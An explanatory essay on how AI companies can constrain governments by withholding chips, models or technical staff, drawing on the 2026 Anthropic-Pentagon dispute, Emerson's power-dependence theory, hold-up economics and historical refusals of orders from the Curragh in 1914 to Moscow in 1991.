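# How AI companies can constrain governments by withholding chips, models or staff

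## How governments depend on AI companies, and what a refusal costs them

Governments use AI to sort intelligence, run logistics and help identify military targets. For more demanding work they want frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, which a handful of private companies make. Private companies also own most of the chips that run the models and employ most of the people who know how to build them. Such a company can refuse to work with a government, set conditions for doing so, or stop working with it.

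Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether the company could rule out certain military uses. The Pentagon began replacing Claude, even though a senior official conceded during the dispute that this would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*.

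Leverage is the power to change another party's conduct by threatening to withhold something it needs. Anthropic's leverage over the Pentagon depended on whether the Pentagon could find a substitute, meaning another supplier, product or person that can do the same job, though less well or more slowly. It depended equally on the switching time, the period between losing a supplier and having a working substitute. A government with a good substitute that takes two years to put in place is in more trouble than one with a mediocre substitute it can use tomorrow.

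### Chips, models and staff

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough specialised chips can run the model. Chips on this scale sit in data centres, and most of those are American. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the US share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at roughly 75 percent and China's at 15. He gives no source for the figures and thinks they understate China's share, but most governments own very little of this hardware.

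AI developers also depend on other companies' hardware. Anthropic has committed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceX, about $110 billion with Amazon and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion with Google, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. SpaceX owns xAI, whose Grok model competes with Claude for Pentagon work. So although Anthropic can withhold a model from a government, its own suppliers, some of which are rivals, could withhold the chips it uses.

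At the end of 2026, the American companies supplying frontier models to the US government are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Anthropic is shut out of new Pentagon work. Governments can also use open-weight models, which they can run without the developer's help because the weights are published. Chinese firms have spread such models widely abroad, and the American chip designer Nvidia offers the Nemotron family. France has Mistral, and India and Saudi Arabia have domestic models that do well in local languages. Froman thinks none of these has the scale of the leading American and Chinese laboratories.

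Technical staff are the hardest input to count. Training a frontier model takes skilled researchers, and Froman says the leading American laboratories have spent hundreds of millions of dollars poaching them from one another. France responded with a fund of only €30 million to attract top academics. Governments also need engineers to install a model on a secure network, connect it to existing databases and fix it when it fails, and many of these engineers work for the suppliers.

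### From the developer to the soldier

A military user rarely deals with the company that trained the model. A cloud company operates the computers that run it, in a facility that meets the government's security rules, and a contractor builds the software that the user sees. In Claude's case the contractor was Palantir, a defence software company that hosted the model inside secure military networks and offered it largely through the Maven Smart System, its platform for battlefield analysis.

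Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude as deployed at the Pentagon was closer to a chatbot than to a free-roaming agent. It ran on top of older software, was available only in certain places and was not connected to any weapons. For unclassified work, staff reach the models more directly, by logging in to a portal called GenAI.mil. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* reported that the portal serves more than three million Pentagon employees.

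Each company in this chain can add its own restrictions, and the government may have a contract with only one of them. Under a White House memo of December 2025, a vendor that did not develop the model may have to disclose the filters, hidden instructions and extra training it has added. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), which relies on press reports, Pentagon guidance from October 2026 allows for differences in what contractors know, depending on their place in the supply chain and their relationship with the developer. A government buyer may therefore not know whose rule blocked a request.

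The chain also changes which company is hard to replace. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. If so, Palantir doesn't depend much on any one developer, but a military that has built its daily work around Maven depends a good deal on Palantir. The Pentagon's decision to remove Claude from Maven but keep Maven itself is consistent with this.

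### The forms a refusal can take

The simplest way for a company to refuse is to decline a contract, or part of one. Axios reported that in a Pentagon contest for drone software, OpenAI offered to turn spoken commands into digital instructions but not to handle drone control, weapon integration or target selection. A refusal at this stage usually disrupts the government little, since nobody has yet built anything on the product.

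A company can instead sell the model and limit its uses through a usage policy, the contract terms that list what customers may not do. Anthropic's policy excluded fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the government use the model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. Anthropic said that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission. If that is right, the dispute was about future uses and who gets to decide on them.

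A company may also be unable to tell whether a government is obeying its limits on use. Two of Axios' sources disagreed about whether Anthropic could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to know if its terms were being followed. Outsiders have even less access. The Intercept had to sue for the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which covers the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

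Stopping service is the strongest measure when a developer runs the model on its own computers and provides it over the internet, because it can close an account at once. It apparently cannot do this on a classified network. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that after deployment it has no visibility into the model's use and no "kill switch", Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Newsday (2026) also reported, from a 96-page filing, that the company says it cannot manipulate Claude once it is on those networks. Anthropic had a strong incentive to say so, because it was fighting the Pentagon's finding that it posed a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Still, the claim fits the way such networks work. The developer keeps a contractual power to end the licence, but this is slower than shutting off the model,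 and a government may contest it.

Withholding the next version takes longer to harm a government. Its existing copy keeps working, but rivals and adversaries move on to better ones. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that the lead among AI companies changes every month and perhaps every week. Having the servers in its possession doesn't protect a government from falling behind. When Poland bought Maven in November 2026, its defence minister said that the country would hold all the keys because the servers and data would stay with its armed forces. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter on Palantir, pointed out that this doesn't settle who writes and updates the software.

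Finally, a company can withdraw its staff. The model then runs as before until something breaks or someone needs a change. Kahn's description of the Pentagon suggests how soon officials there would notice the loss. She called software changes there "excruciating" and said that installing Microsoft Office takes months. Employees can also push their own company to refuse a government. Axios reported that the laboratories may fear revolts among their engineers.

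### Theories of dependence

Economists and sociologists worked out most of the logic of this dependence long before AI companies existed. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described what he called the influence effect, in which a dominant state arranges its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than it would hurt the state itself. Eichengreen notes that the book was almost ignored at first but has since become a founding text of "geoeconomics".

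Ernest Liu and David Yang recently tested Hirschman's predictions. Their framework, described in Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), measures how much power a country gains from being able to threaten disruption. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners and that the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Size is therefore a poor guide to leverage, and we can infer little from the Pentagon being far bigger than any AI company about which of them could better withstand a break.

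The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the idea its most general form. Power, argued Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, belongs to a relationship and not to a person or group, so that to call someone powerful without saying over whom is empty. Emerson's rule is that the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B depends more on A when B cares more about the goals A can help it reach, and less when B can reach them more easily elsewhere, taking into account what B would give up by going elsewhere. In Emerson's example, a home builder depends more on a lender the more he wants the house, and less if other lenders will give him the money. A's power over B, in this sense, is the amount of resistance A could overcome if it made a demand, and it exists whether or not A ever makes one.

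The same rule applies in reverse, so each party has some power over the other, and the stronger party's advantage is the difference between the two. Emerson thought a lopsided relation was unstable and listed four ways it can move back towards balance. If the company is stronger, the government can want the product less or find other suppliers. It can also make the company care more about what the government offers, such as money or standing, or cut off the company's other sources of those things, which Emerson thought weaker parties did by forming coalitions. All four have counterparts in AI policy, and the last is by far the least friendly. Emerson did not include giving in on the list. The weaker side may change its values so that complying is less painful, which he called cost reduction, but he observed that this leaves it just as exposed to the next demand.

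Economists of the firm use the concept of hold-up to explain why dependence so often grows after a contract is signed, which Emerson's theory does not explain. The key notion is asset specificity, the degree to which an investment is worth more inside one relationship than outside it. The Mises Institute says Oliver Williamson stressed this point most. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Williamson treated firms and contracts as ways of governing such relationships.

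The standard example of a holdup is Fisher Body, which built plants to supply car bodies to General Motors. The plants were worth more in that role than in any other. *Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) explains that General Motors could then threaten to impose a capital loss on Fisher by no longer buying from it, and could use that threat to claim part of the return Fisher had expected on its investment. The same threat would have had no force before Fisher built the plants.

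In that story the buyer forces worse terms on the supplier. With AI, both sides make investments that are worth less outside the relationship. The military pays for security reviews, connects the model to its data and trains people to work with it. The developer gets clearance for secret work and builds a special version for a customer unlike any other, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Each side can then demand better terms by threatening to leave. A refusal does more damage in the third year of a contract than in the first week because both sides have invested more by then.

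In *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman moved the argument from pairs to networks. Large networks tend to produce hubs, a few points through which most traffic passes. Farrell and Newman argue that a state with authority over a hub can use it to watch others (the "panopticon effect") or to cut them off (the "chokepoint effect"), but it also needs the legal and institutional means to do so. The United States and its allies had the legal means to do both in financial messaging. In internet communications, the United States could watch others but lacked the domestic institutions to order other countries cut off.

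Farrell and Newman wrote about states, and companies differ somewhat. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, widens the definition to any "actor" that exploits its place in a network, which includes companies. But on a classified network, a developer that can neither see how its model is used nor shut it down has no panopticon and only a slow chokepoint. A foreign government that depends on an American model depends on both the company and Washington, whereas the US government has jurisdiction over the company. This is one reason to expect the same refusal to have less force against the US government than against a foreign one.

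Farrell and Newman argued against liberal scholars, notably Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who held that networks have several possible hubs and that imbalances shrink as others fill the gaps. Events in the United States in 2026 partly supported Keohane and Nye. In May the Pentagon opened its classified systems to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX and a start-up called Reflection AI, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. But the eight were not all full substitutes for Anthropic, because Reflection had not yet released a model and several of the eight said their technology would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the uses Anthropic had excluded.

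### A formula for the loss

Emerson declined to say exactly how need and alternatives combine, calling that an empirical question. For a government that loses an AI supplier, a rough accounting is possible. Take a period of H months. Let V be the monthly value of the supplier's product and S the monthly value of the substitute. Let T be the switching time in months, B the monthly value the government still gets while switching, and C the one-off cost of the switch. Then:

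Loss = T(V − B) + C + (H − T)(V − S)

The first term is what the government loses while it has no proper replacement. C covers engineering, security approval and retraining. The last term is what the government loses by using a worse product for the rest of the period.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that H = 24, V = 10, S = 9, B = 4, T = 6 and C = 8. The government has a shortfall of 6 a month for six months, pays 8 to switch, and then has a shortfall of 1 a month for the remaining eighteen months. It loses 62 units in total, compared with the 240 the product would have been worth over the two years. The table varies these numbers.

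| Invented case | T(V − B) | C | (H − T)(V − S) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 36 | 8 | 18 | 62 |
| Old model stays usable during the switch (B = 10) | 0 | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Second supplier already installed (T = 0.5, C = 1) | 3 | 1 | 23.5 | 27.5 |
| Both of these | 0 | 1 | 23.5 | 24.5 |
| No substitute at all (T = 24, C = 0) | 144 | 0 | 0 | 144 |

Keeping the old model running and keeping a second supplier ready work almost equally well here, and doing both adds little. The second supplier is safer, though, because it is available whatever the first one does, while the old model stays usable only if the contract, the company or a court allows it.

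Each extra month of switching loses the government S − B, the gap between the substitute and making do. In the invented case that is 5 units a month, five times the monthly loss from the substitute's lower quality. A government worried about refusals should therefore care more about how fast it can install the second-best model than about how much worse that model is than the best one.

Better procurement cannot fix the case in the last row, where every capable supplier refuses the same use. The government then has no substitute, however many contracts it holds. Something like this nearly happened in 2026. Scientific American reported that OpenAI signed a deal for the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion and then, after a backlash from its staff and the public, added surveillance limits like those Anthropic had wanted.

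The Pentagon's replacement of Claude gives some idea of the real values. The department gave formal notice in early March 2026 and set a six-month phase-out. By mid-June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows, according to Fortune (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on September 10 Michael said about 90 percent of classified work had moved and that he expected to finish that month. That makes T about seven months for the whole job and rather less for Maven, which Michael said had switched months earlier. These are the Pentagon's own figures, and it had reason to make the move look fast because it wanted to win a court case and impress other suppliers.

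Replacing a model takes longer than installing the new one, because each connection to other software has to be removed piece by piece, the replacement has to pass security review, and users have to unlearn the old model's mistakes. Kahn worries that users will keep checking for the errors Claude used to make while its successor makes different ones. Deployment is slow even on unclassified systems. OpenAI signed its agreement for GenAI.mil in February 2026, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon announced ChatGPT's arrival there on August 31.

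The phase-out kept B high because the Pentagon could still use Claude while it brought in replacements. That put the Pentagon closer to the second row of the table than to the first. A supplier that could have withdrawn overnight would have had far more leverage.

V − S is harder to estimate, and may even have been negative. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. An unnamed official, however, told Vincent that with a personal Claude subscription at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the complaint was mostly about GenAI.mil, which did not let the official build agents or connect the model to an inbox. Much of a model's value to a government depends on how well the government has installed it, and changing suppliers does not improve the installation.

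The formula's main weakness is that it gives every month equal weight. The US military used Claude during the Iran conflict of 2026. Losing a targeting or intelligence tool for one month of a war could harm a government more than losing it for a year of peace, so a company's leverage may depend as much on when it withholds its product as on how good the product is.

### When a threat to refuse is credible

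A company that refuses also loses revenue (R) and risks retaliation (P, the harm it expects from it), but it keeps the value it places on its limit (L). Refusing is worthwhile when L is greater than R + P.

Revenue is often the smallest of these for a large developer. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, and no customer accounted for more than 10 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Revenue would matter much more to a small company that depends on defence contracts. Government work also attracts companies for reasons other than money. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they regard the Pentagon as an attractive customer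 despite its contracting rules.

Retaliation can hurt a company much more than losing the contract, because a government regulates companies as well as buying from them. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's wording when he announced the measures against Anthropic, taken at face value, would have required Nvidia to stop selling the company chips. Such a ban would be a severe form of Emerson's fourth balancing operation. The formal designation was much narrower, and Anthropic's sales kept growing. Anthropic still warns investors in its prospectus that its public positions on AI could bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

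Retaliating against an AI company also hurts the government. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was telling a court that Anthropic was a risk, other agencies were working out how to use the company's new Mythos model to protect their systems from cyberattack. A government that needs a company for other work will find it harder to carry out its harsher threats.

The value of the limit, L, is the hardest quantity to observe. Anthropic justified its own limit by saying that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. A company may also hold to a limit because dropping it would make engineers leave or customers think less of the company. Outsiders cannot observe any of this directly, and a company that intends to give in has good reason to sound as firm as one that does not.

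A threat to refuse is credible when the company can carry it out, would be better off doing so than giving way, and can convince the government of both. Whether a credible threat works depends on whether the government would lose more from the refusal than from conceding, which would mean giving up the use it wants and setting an example for other suppliers. The Pentagon was clearly thinking about that example. Axios reported an acknowledgement that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

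Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company values its limit at 15 and expects to lose 3 in revenue and 10 through retaliation if it refuses. It will refuse, since 15 is more than 13. Suppose also that the government values unrestricted use at 40. With no preparation, it would lose 62 if the company withdrew, so it does better to accept the limit. With a second supplier installed, it would lose 27.5, so it does better to let the company go. The company is equally willing to refuse in both cases. The government could also raise the expected retaliation from 10 to 13 without changing its own preparations. The company would then lose 16 by refusing, and its threat would no longer be credible.

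## Soldiers and officials who refused orders, 1914 to 1991

Soldiers and civil servants can also withhold work that a government needs. To clear a square of protesters, a ruler depends on people to pass on the order, drive the lorries, pay the troops and ultimately shoot. If enough of them refuse and the ruler cannot replace them in time, they have a veto by refusal, the power to stop an action by not taking part in it. People tried to use this power several times in the twentieth century, both to defend lawful governments and to defy them.

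### Why most soldiers obey

The political scientist Samuel Huntington thought professionalism would make officers obey civilian leaders. *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003) summarises his account: civilians leave officers free to run military affairs, and in return the officers carry out the wishes of whichever civilians legitimately hold office.

Peter Feaver disputed this in *Armed Servants* (2003). He treats the civilian leader as a principal and the soldier as an agent, as an economist might treat an employer and an employee. The soldier "works" by doing what the civilian wants and "shirks" by pursuing other goals, which includes foot-dragging and leaks to the press as well as disobedience. The choice depends on whether civilians are likely to notice and punish shirking. Feaver's main example, according to Owens, is President Truman's dismissal of General MacArthur. After an unpopular president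 fired a military hero, American officers spent the rest of the Cold War expecting to be punished if they shirked.

The core of this can be put in one line. Let G be what an officer gains by not carrying out an order, such as a clear conscience or a political result. Let K be the cost of punishment and p the chance of it. The officer shirks when:

G > pK

Foot-dragging keeps p, the probability of punishment, low because superiors find it hard to prove. When officers refuse openly, p depends on whether the government can do without them. It can easily court-martial one general, but it would have no army if it court-martialed most of its officers.

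So each officer has to guess what the others will do. Naunihal Singh built a theory of military coups around this problem in *Seizing Power* (2014), using 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argued that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing" (a definition quoted in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*), rather than a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one. Officers in Ghana told him that their own politics had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side and to keep their soldiers alive. Plotters therefore head for the radio station, because they will probably win if they can persuade everyone that they already have. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook.

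Feaver's and Singh's ideas fit together. Suppose an officer thinks there is a probability q that enough others will refuse to make punishment impossible. Then p = 1 − q, and the officer refuses when:

q > 1 − G/K

With invented values of G = 2 and K = 10, the officer refuses only if the chance that enough others will join is above 80 percent. If G rises to 6, the chance only has to be above 40 percent. An army may carry out an order that every officer privately hates, because each expects the rest to obey.

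Singh's critics accept much of this but think he left out where such expectations come from. Orbach (2017) objects in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana and that his data begin only in 1950. In Tokyo in 1936, young officers seized much of the city centre, and some generals sympathized with them until the emperor explicitly ordered the army to put the revolt down. After that, nobody with influence could support them. Officers' beliefs about one another depended on what they all believed about the emperor. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz similarly suggests that some plotters may fail to send a convincing message because the government they are attacking is popular.

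### The Curragh, 1914

In March 1914 Britain's Liberal government was preparing to give Ireland its own parliament, a policy known as Home Rule. Unionists in the northern province of Ulster had raised a volunteer force of about 100,000 men to resist it. The government decided to send troops to guard arms depots in and near Ulster. J. E. B. Seely, the war secretary, told the House of Commons that these moves were purely precautionary (Hansard, 1914).

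Sir Arthur Paget, who commanded the army in Ireland, briefed his senior officers in Dublin on 20 March. Mulvagh's *The Curragh Crisis, March 1914* reports that Paget told them officers from Ulster could "disappear" during the operation and that the army would dismiss anyone else who objected on grounds of conscience. Brigadier General Hubert Gough then consulted his cavalry brigade, part of which was at the Curragh camp. Sixty of its seventy officers said they would rather resign than fight in Ulster.

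Seely at first treated these officers as replaceable. He ordered the senior ones to London, relieved them of command and sent others to take over. When Gough arrived, he said he had expected an attack on Ulster, and would have gone to Belfast without question if he had simply been ordered there. Seely then offered him a written assurance, adding two paragraphs of his own to a text that the Cabinet had considered. These kept the government's right to use troops to maintain order, but said it had no intention of using that right to crush political opposition to Home Rule. Gough asked the head of the army, Sir John French, whether this meant he would not have to lead his brigade against Ulster to enforce the bill. French wrote "I should read it so" on the document.

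According to Hansard, Seely conceded to the Commons two days later that it looked as if "an officer asked for conditions, and that his conditions were accepted". Prime Minister Asquith repudiated the added paragraphs. Seely, French and the army's adjutant-general resigned.

Historians still argue over what to call the events at the Curragh. Blake, in *The Curragh Incident*, says it "certainly was not" a mutiny, and Mulvagh agrees, because the officers never disobeyed an actual order. The troops did move to the depots. Most officers in Ireland did not openly side with Gough, and Sir Charles Fergusson, who commanded an infantry division there, insisted that the army had to obey orders regardless of what its members thought of the policy.

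The government could have found sixty other cavalry officers, but it no longer knew whether the next unit would march. In April the Ulster Volunteers landed about 24,000 rifles, confident that the army would not move against them. Irish nationalists drew the same conclusion and armed themselves too. Asquith had withdrawn the written promise by then, but this did not restore the government's power to coerce Ulster.

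Paget did much to cause this. He asked officers what they would do in a hypothetical case, which gave them a reason to consult one another and discover that most of them agreed. This raised q in the formula. If he had given an ordinary order to go north, each officer would have had to guess what the others would do.

### The Kapp putsch, 1920

Germany had two refusals of orders within a few days in March 1920. Captain Hermann Ehrhardt led a naval brigade of about 5,000 men, one of many right-wing volunteer units left over from the war. The government ordered it disbanded, but General Walther von Lüttwitz defied the order, and on the night of 12 March the brigade marched on Berlin to install Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, as chancellor.

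The defence minister, Gustav Noske, asked his generals to fight. All but one advised against it, according to *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (Brecht, 1966), a memoir by a senior Chancellery official. General Hans von Seeckt's reason was that the German army does not shoot at the German army. Noske had no other force that could stop the brigade, so most of the cabinet fled, first to Dresden and then to Stuttgart. On the way out, the government's press chief handed Brecht a call for a general strike to pass on to the newspapers.

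Brecht collected the Chancellery's official stamps so that Kapp's decrees would lack them, and carried them out in his coat pocket. Before he left, one of Kapp's men asked him to work for the new chancellor. Brecht said he knew only the constitutional chancellor and had sworn an oath to the constitution. The man pointed out that Brecht had also sworn an oath to the Kaiser and had then worked for the republic. Brecht replied that the last imperial chancellor had told officials to work for the republic, while nobody with lawful authority had told them to work for Kapp.

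Other officials in the Berlin ministries stayed loyal, and the central bank refused to pay the rebels, as German History in Documents and Images recounts. By 15 March the strike had halted traffic in Berlin and cut off electricity, gas and water. Up to 12 million workers joined the strike across Germany. Kapp's soldiers could occupy the ministries but could not run them or the power stations, and Kapp gave up on 17 March.

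Brecht attributes the collapse of Kapp's coup equally to the shallowness of the plot, the resistance of the workers and the loyalty of most senior ministry officials. He was one of those officials, so his account may be too generous to them. In the eastern provinces the bureaucracy went along with Kapp, and many senior officials elsewhere waited to see who would win. Because the strikers, the bank and the ministries all refused within the same few days, it is hard to say how long Kapp would have lasted against any one of them alone.

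Brecht also explains why the same officials were much less effective against Hitler. In 1920 the constitutional president had fled from the rebels, so an official who obeyed the law had to refuse Kapp. In 1932 and 1933 the president himself appointed the new chancellors. Most ministry officials supported the president both times.

### Algiers, 1961

In April 1961, four retired French generals tried to stop President Charles de Gaulle from moving towards independence for Algeria. In a referendum that January, 75 percent of voters had approved self-determination. On the night of 21 April, a parachute regiment of about 1,000 men took the main points of Algiers in three hours. Several other elite regiments joined the revolt. Its leader, Maurice Challe, had until recently commanded all French forces in Algeria.

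Most of the soldiers in Algeria, however, were conscripts. On 23 April de Gaulle appeared on television and radio in his old uniform and forbade any French soldier to carry out the rebels' orders. The conscripts heard him on transistor radios, which had recently become cheap and common. Many refused to follow rebel officers, and in some places they locked them up. The commanders in Oran and Constantine had already declined to join the revolt. Challe surrendered on 26 April. The only person known to have died was a loyal sergeant whom paratroopers shot dead at a radio transmitter.

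The rebels had no substitute for the conscripts. A few thousand professional soldiers could seize a city, but they could not hold Algeria, fight its independence movement and threaten Paris at the same time. De Gaulle's broadcast told the conscripts what the law was, and everyone in the barracks knew that the others had heard it too. Singh describes rebels using the radio to make their own victory look certain, whereas here a government used it to make the rebels look likely to fail.

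### Beijing and Leipzig, 1989

The Chinese government overcame a general's refusal by replacing him. In May 1989, as protesters filled Tiananmen Square, the army told Major General Xu Qinxian to lead the 38th Group Army into Beijing to enforce martial law. Xu declined to lead it, arguing that the protests were a political problem that needed a political solution. His superiors removed him, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison.

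The 38th Group Army entered the city under other officers. On the night of 3 June its soldiers fired on crowds in western Beijing, in an operation that killed hundreds of people at least. Xu commanded one of the best formations in China, but his superiors had two weeks to replace him and could call on troops from several other regions. They also kept his refusal out of the news. Some officers heard rumours, but Xu had no way to tell the rest of the army what he had done. The head of the Communist Party had opposed martial law, but he had lost his power by then.

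On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The authorities had assembled several thousand police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and many of the marchers feared a massacre like the one in Beijing. Some militiamen failed to report for duty. Three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two others in an appeal for calm, which was broadcast over loudspeakers across the city centre. The acting party chief in the district asked Berlin for instructions and got no clear answer in time. The crowd was much larger than he had expected, and he let it pass.

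No order to shoot came in Leipzig, so nobody had to disobey one. Officials who might have forced a decision chose not to, which was closer to what Feaver calls shirking than to refusal. East Germany's leaders could also no longer rely on Soviet troops in place of their own. Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising there in 1953, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev kept the troops in their barracks. Erich Honecker gave up the party leadership nine days after the march, and the Berlin Wall opened a month after it.

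### Moscow, 1991

On 18 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, had Gorbachev confined at his holiday home. The next day they announced that they had taken power, and they sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the newly elected president of Russia, held out in the Russian parliament building with a large crowd outside. The plotters needed to take the building and relied on Alpha, the KGB's elite counter-terrorist unit, to do it.

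Alpha's officers would not attack. Their later accounts differ on whether they refused a formal order or made clear in advance that they would not take part. They had reason to be cautious because Alpha had stormed the television tower in Vilnius in January, where civilians died, and the leaders in Moscow had then denied responsibility. In August, an officer deciding whether to obey also had to consider that he could be punished for obeying if Yeltsin won.

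Singh's explanation gives less weight to any one unit. As Orbach summarises it, the plotters had far more force than Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting in great numbers. By the night of 20 August the plotters were almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they called off the attack. The two accounts are compatible, since Alpha's reluctance would have helped convince the plotters of this. If Singh is right, a ruler may back down because he expects his troops to refuse, even if they haven't yet done so.

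The case suggests that the support of senior generals is not always enough for a coup to succeed. The plotters controlled the top of the army and the KGB, but they lacked people lower down who would act on their orders. The commander of the air force opposed the coup, so the Strategy Bridge's reviewer goes too far in saying that all the high-level officers backed it. The coup collapsed on 21 August 1991, after three civilians had died in a clash with armoured vehicles. Gorbachev returned to office, but the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of the year.

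### Evidence from 323 campaigns

Famous cases may mislead, so a larger sample helps. Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), compiled data on 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to bring down a regime, end an occupation or win secession or self-determination. They counted a campaign as successful if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. By this measure, 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded.

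They recorded defection by security forces as a yes or no. A yes required large-scale, systematic breakdowns in carrying out the regime's orders, so ordinary desertions didn't count. Neither did refusals by civil servants like Brecht.

Stephan and Chenoweth found that defection multiplied the odds of success by 4.4 among the 234 campaigns in which the regime cracked down violently. When they looked at the 94 nonviolent campaigns separately, the figure was 46.5. For the 173 violent campaigns it was 2.1, which was not statistically significant.

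The paper describes the second figure as making success forty-six times more likely, but it is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Leaving partial successes aside, a campaign with a 20 percent chance of success has odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.4 raises the chance to about 53 percent, and multiplying them by 46.5 raises it to about 92 percent. The larger figure probably rests on very few nonviolent campaigns that failed despite defections, so its exact value is not very reliable.

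A more serious objection is that soldiers may change sides because a campaign is already winning. Singh's interviews suggest that officers think this way. Stephan and Chenoweth counted any defection up to the end of a campaign, so their data don't distinguish an army that switched in the first week from one that switched on the last afternoon. They acknowledge that their design cannot establish causality because it leaves out timing.

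The refusals in Algiers and Moscow plainly helped to decide the outcome. The conscripts in Algiers refused while the rebels still held the city, and Alpha balked in Moscow while the plotters still had most of the tanks. In Berlin in 1920, however, Lüttwitz's commanders abandoned him only after the strike had beaten him. A dataset that coded all three as defections would overstate how often defection was the cause.

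Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections than violent ones, but found no significant difference. Security forces defected in only 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so almost half succeeded without such defections. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians and bureaucrats may have shifted their loyalty instead, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. Larger campaigns also seem more likely to produce defections. Levine's *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a summary of the pair's later book, reports that 60 percent of the larger nonviolent campaigns saw them. But large campaigns also look the most likely to win, so the same problem of timing applies.

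The study found that international sanctions and open support from foreign states had no detectable benefit for nonviolent campaigns. But its account of East Timor suggests that outsiders can sometimes matter. After Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people at a funeral procession there in 1991, the US Congress cut funding for training Indonesia's military and the State Department blocked a transfer of fighter jets. Indonesia allowed a vote on independence in 1999, but by then its dictator had fallen and its economy was under strain, so the American measures were at most one cause among several.

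### When a refusal works

| Case | Who refused | Could the other side replace them in time? | Did they know others would refuse? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curragh, 1914 | About 60 officers | Yes, but it feared more would follow | Yes | The government gave an assurance and later withdrew it |
| Berlin, 12–13 March 1920 | Nearly all the generals present | No | Yes | The elected government fled |
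| Berlin, 13–17 March 1920 | Officials, the central bank, strikers | No | Yes, once the strike began | The putsch collapsed |
| Algiers, 1961 | Conscripts and some commanders | No | Yes, after the broadcast | The putsch collapsed |
| Beijing, 1989 | One general | Yes | No | The army entered the city |
| Leipzig, 1989 | Some militiamen and local officials | Not that evening | Partly | The march went ahead |
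| Moscow, 1991 | Alpha and other units | Not that night | Partly | The coup collapsed |

Refusers seem to need many others on their side, but not necessarily a majority. Gough's sixty officers were a tiny part of the British army, but they influenced the government because it thought the rest of the army felt the same way. Xu had a far more important command, but his refusal changed nothing because his superiors correctly expected others to carry out his orders. A supplier is in much the same position as Xu if its competitors are willing to take over its contract.

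Whether a ruler can replace people who refuse orders depends on how much skill their work takes and how much time the ruler has. Kapp had thousands of armed men but nobody to run the banks or the waterworks. The Chinese leadership had two weeks to turn to other generals, while the plotters in Moscow had only one night. Some people fear AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials because rulers would then depend less on human skill.

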